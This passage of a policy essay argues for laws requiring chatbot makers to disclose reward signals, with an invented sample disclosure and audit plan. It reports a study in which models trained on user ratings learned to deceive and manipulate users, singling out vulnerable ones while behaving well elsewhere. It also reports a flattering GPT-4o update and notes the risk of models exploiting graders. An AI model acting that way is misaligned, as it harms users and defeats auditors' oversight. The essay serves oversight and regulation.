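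DeepSeek's public page about its chatbot models is less informative. DeepSeek says it trains them on pairs of questions and answers, most from its researchers and a small portion "potentially based on user input". It doesn't name a reward signal there, mention ratings or explain how it chooses which version to release. DeepSeek doesn't say which rule the page is meant to satisfy, so it may not be the company's notice under Article 16. The page still shows that a company can describe its training at length without disclosing what the training rewarded.

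In July 2026, China added rules for chatbots that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and services that answer factual questions are exempt unless they offer such interaction. Article 10 forbids companies to make addiction or dependence a goal of the service, according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). As with the American rules on companion chatbots, enforcing the ban could reveal what a company had rewarded its chatbot for.

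China's new rules on AI companion and emotional interaction services don't expressly require companies to report their chatbots' reward signals. Companies must send the regulator a safety assessment when they launch such a chatbot, and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers training data handling and how long people use the service, but the required topics don't include rewards. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) confirms that the 2022 filing and transparency duties still apply.

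China's 2022 rules cap fines at 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, and the new rules cap them at twice that, although regulators can also order a company to stop offering a human-like chatbot. A legislature elsewhere would want much larger fines and would want to choose carefully who receives the filings. In China, the authority that receives them also polices companies' content and enforces their duty to uphold "mainstream value orientations".

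### Why published guidelines don't reveal the reward

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution already explain in detail how the companies want their chatbots to behave. A chatbot maker might argue that these documents are a better disclosure than a list of rewards, because ordinary people can read them and compare them with the answers they get.

Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe how a company intends its models to behave, but its training can reward something else. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter people.

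Guidelines do influence training. OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among its reward signals, and Anthropic uses its constitution to train its Claude models. But a reader can't tell how much weight agreement with the guidelines had relative to users' ratings, or how the grading software applied a phrase like "be helpful".

### Why a list of weights can mislead

A reward signal affects training only to the extent that it scores some answers higher than others. If legislators required companies to publish only the weight of each signal, the weights could give a false impression of how much each signal affects training.

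In the earlier café plan example, the candid answer stayed ahead despite a 20% weight on predicted thumbs-up ratings, because the main reward model scored it clearly higher. Suppose instead that the main reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores.

| Signal | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward model | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.70 | Candid answer gains 0.032 |
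| Thumbs-up predictor | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Flattering answer gains 0.100 |
| Total reward | | 0.672 | 0.740 | Flattering answer leads by 0.068 |

The company could truthfully publish that 80% of the weight was on careful raters' judgments, yet training would favour flattery.

A better measure multiplies each weight by the spread of its scores, meaning how much they typically vary among answers to the same question:

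influence = weight × spread

If the main reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the thumbs-up predictions have a standard deviation of 0.20, their influences are 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040, so the thumbs-up predictions have two and a half times the influence with a quarter of the weight. A signal that gave every answer 0.9 would have no influence at any weight, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which one scores highest.

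A company could also change the published weight without changing the training. If it expressed the thumbs-up prediction as a percentage instead of a probability from 0 to 1, it would divide the weight by 100. The table would then show a weight of 0.002, but the model would learn the same behaviour. Some developers adjust all scores to the same spread before adding them up. The weights are then a fair guide to how much each score matters, but readers would need to know that the developer had made this adjustment.

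A signal's average influence can hide large differences between questions and between answers. Thumbs-up predictions may vary a lot among answers to a question about divorce but hardly at all among answers to a sum. A safety penalty may be zero for nearly every answer but decisive for the few that explain how to make a weapon. Influence also changes during training. Once a chatbot has learned to satisfy the raters, its answers will all score well with them, and the other signals will matter more. A regulator should therefore ask for figures from the beginning and end of the training run, with separate figures for personal advice.

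### A sample disclosure

The following one-page disclosure is for Wren 4, an invented chatbot. Its contents are based mainly on Reward Reports, but the answers must be short and checkable.

| Line | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| 1. Version | Wren 4, released on 3 March 2027. We trained the model ourselves. |
| 2. Reward signals, by share of influence | Paid raters' judgments 30%, accuracy checks 30%, predicted thumbs-up ratings 20%, safety checks 20%. |
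| 3. User behaviour in training | We used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from adults, collected since June 2026. We did not use conversation length, return visits or purchases. |
| 4. Stage | Ratings entered only through the reward. We did not use them to choose example answers for the model to imitate. |
| 5. Choice of version | We tested four candidates on 1% of users for two weeks. Three passed our accuracy and safety tests. Of those, we released the one that brought the most users back within seven days. |
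| 6. Known problems | Wren 4 agreed with a mistaken user in 9% of our test conversations. Wren 3 did so in 6%. |
| 7. Changes | 9 November 2026: added predicted thumbs-up ratings to the reward, at 8% of influence. 12 January 2027: raised this to 20%, because testers found Wren curt. |

Line 5 would probably surprise users most, and a law that covered only training would have let the company leave it out. Lines 6 and 7 together suggest that the ratings made Wren more likely to agree with people, but they don't prove it, since the company may have changed other things between the two versions.

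The regulator would receive the calculation behind line 2.

| Signal | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' judgments | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 30% |
| Accuracy checks | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 30% |
| Predicted thumbs-up ratings | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 20% |
| Safety checks | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 20% |

Publishing the shares and filing the weights without making them public would give users the more meaningful figure while revealing less that competitors could use. Legislators could also require disclosure of the targets of the teams that train the chatbot or approve releases, as the Better Feeds model bill does for feeds.

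The company should have to update the page on the day it releases a version with a changed reward. China's deadline of 10 working days would be too long, because OpenAI released and withdrew its April 2025 update in less time. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model should have to name the model on line 1 and link to its developer's page. Otherwise the company behind a companion app could leave lines 2 to 4 blank because it did none of the training.

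### How an auditor could check each line

An auditor with access to the company's records could check most of the page.

| Line | What the auditor would examine |
|---|---|
| 1. Version | Digital fingerprints of the model that users reach and of the one the training run produced |
| 2. Reward signals | The run's configuration, and the scores of several thousand answers from its logs |
| 3. User behaviour | The data behind every reward model, traced to its source, and the instructions given to raters |
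| 4. Stage | The datasets for each stage and the rules for selecting them |
| 5. Choice of version | Test results for all four candidates, and the messages in which managers made the decision |
| 6. Known problems | The auditor's own test conversations with Wren 4 |
| 7. Changes | The dated history of the configuration files |

For line 2, the auditor could add up the listed signals for each logged answer and compare the sum with the total reward the software recorded. A difference would mean the company had omitted a signal or misstated a weight.

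Line 3 is harder to audit because it includes a denial. A company could keep conversation length out of its data and still reward it, for example by instructing paid raters to prefer answers that invite another question. An auditor would find no engagement signal in the configuration and would have to read the raters' instructions to discover the reward.

Line 5 concerns people's reasons, which a company can misdescribe, so an auditor could look at the pattern of its choices over several years. Suppose a company claims to choose versions for accuracy alone, but for nine of its last ten releases it picked whichever of four candidates had the best retention. If retention were unrelated to accuracy, the chance of picking the candidate with the best retention at least nine times would be about 1 in 34,000. The company could reply that people return to accurate chatbots, and the auditor would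 then check whether the chosen versions were the most accurate.

All this depends on the company having kept its records. Missing evidence about past changes limited KPMG's audit of TikTok. A chatbot law should therefore require companies to keep the configurations, reward logs and test results for every candidate they try on users, including those they reject. Only line 6 is easy to check without the company's help, since anyone can hold test conversations with a chatbot.

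### Objections to publishing reward signals

Companies will object that disclosure would let rivals copy them, and AI developers do learn from each other's training methods. DeepSeek used two kinds of reward, for accuracy and for format, to train its experimental model R1-Zero (Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*), and it described them in a research paper. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1, the related model that DeepSeek released.

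That is a good reason to withhold a complete recipe, but not the sample page, which doesn't include the raters' judgments, the trained reward models or the code. A competitor that learned that predicted thumbs-up ratings had 20% of the influence would still need millions of ratings of its own, and its scores would have a different spread. The company could also ask the regulator to keep its table confidential under any applicable trade-secret rules.

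A second worry is that disclosure would help people manipulate a chatbot's training. A hotel chain that knew ratings affected training could pay people to give a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot recommended its hotels. The page would add little to this risk, because the thumbs buttons are already visible to everyone and OpenAI has already disclosed that it used such ratings in one update. Publishing the exact instructions for an automated grader would be riskier, so those should go in the regulator's file instead. If published, they could end up in the text that later models learn from, and a model trained on that text might find ways to exploit its grader sooner.

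Developers may also say that their rewards are too complex to describe. R1-Zero had only two rewards, but a commercial chatbot may have dozens of graders, and advice about a marriage is much harder to score than a sum. A reward model is a large neural network, so nobody can list everything that raises its score. But its developer can state whose ratings the model was trained to predict, as OpenAI did for its thumbs signal in a sentence or two. The law could require a separate entry for every signal with at least 5% of the influence and let companies group the rest. Signals based on user behaviour should have their own entry however small they are, because otherwise a company could hide engagement in the group by splitting it into ten signals of 4% each.

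The most likely problem is vague answers. TikTok explains little about its suggested searches in Europe, and the EU's own sample answer for AI developers is also vague. A company asked for its "purposes" will write that it wants to be helpful. A yes-or-no question about whether conversation length affected the reward, with a large fine for a false answer, leaves less room for vagueness. Under the First Amendment, it would also be easier for an American state to defend requiring facts like this than requiring a company's account of what makes a good answer.

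The most serious objection is that knowing the objective doesn't let people predict how the chatbot will behave. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and their colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

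A disclosure for those models would have listed "positive user feedback", which sounds harmless. Ordinary tests could also have missed the problem. If an auditor held 500 conversations while posing as randomly chosen users, about 10 would involve a vulnerable user. A chatbot that manipulated only those 10 would still have behaved well in 98% of the conversations.

That experiment used simulated users, so it can't show how often real ratings lead to manipulation. OpenAI's April 2025 update affected real users but combined several changes. Neither case shows how to calculate a chatbot's behaviour from its list of rewards.

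The list still helps auditors decide what to test. An auditor who knew that user feedback was part of the reward could pose as a lonely, unwell or easily persuaded user in all 500 conversations, and would have a good chance of catching what a random sample would miss. The law could also require the company to train a smaller model with and without the feedback signal and report the difference in line 6. That would cost much less than retraining the full chatbot, though a small model may not respond to the signal in the same way.
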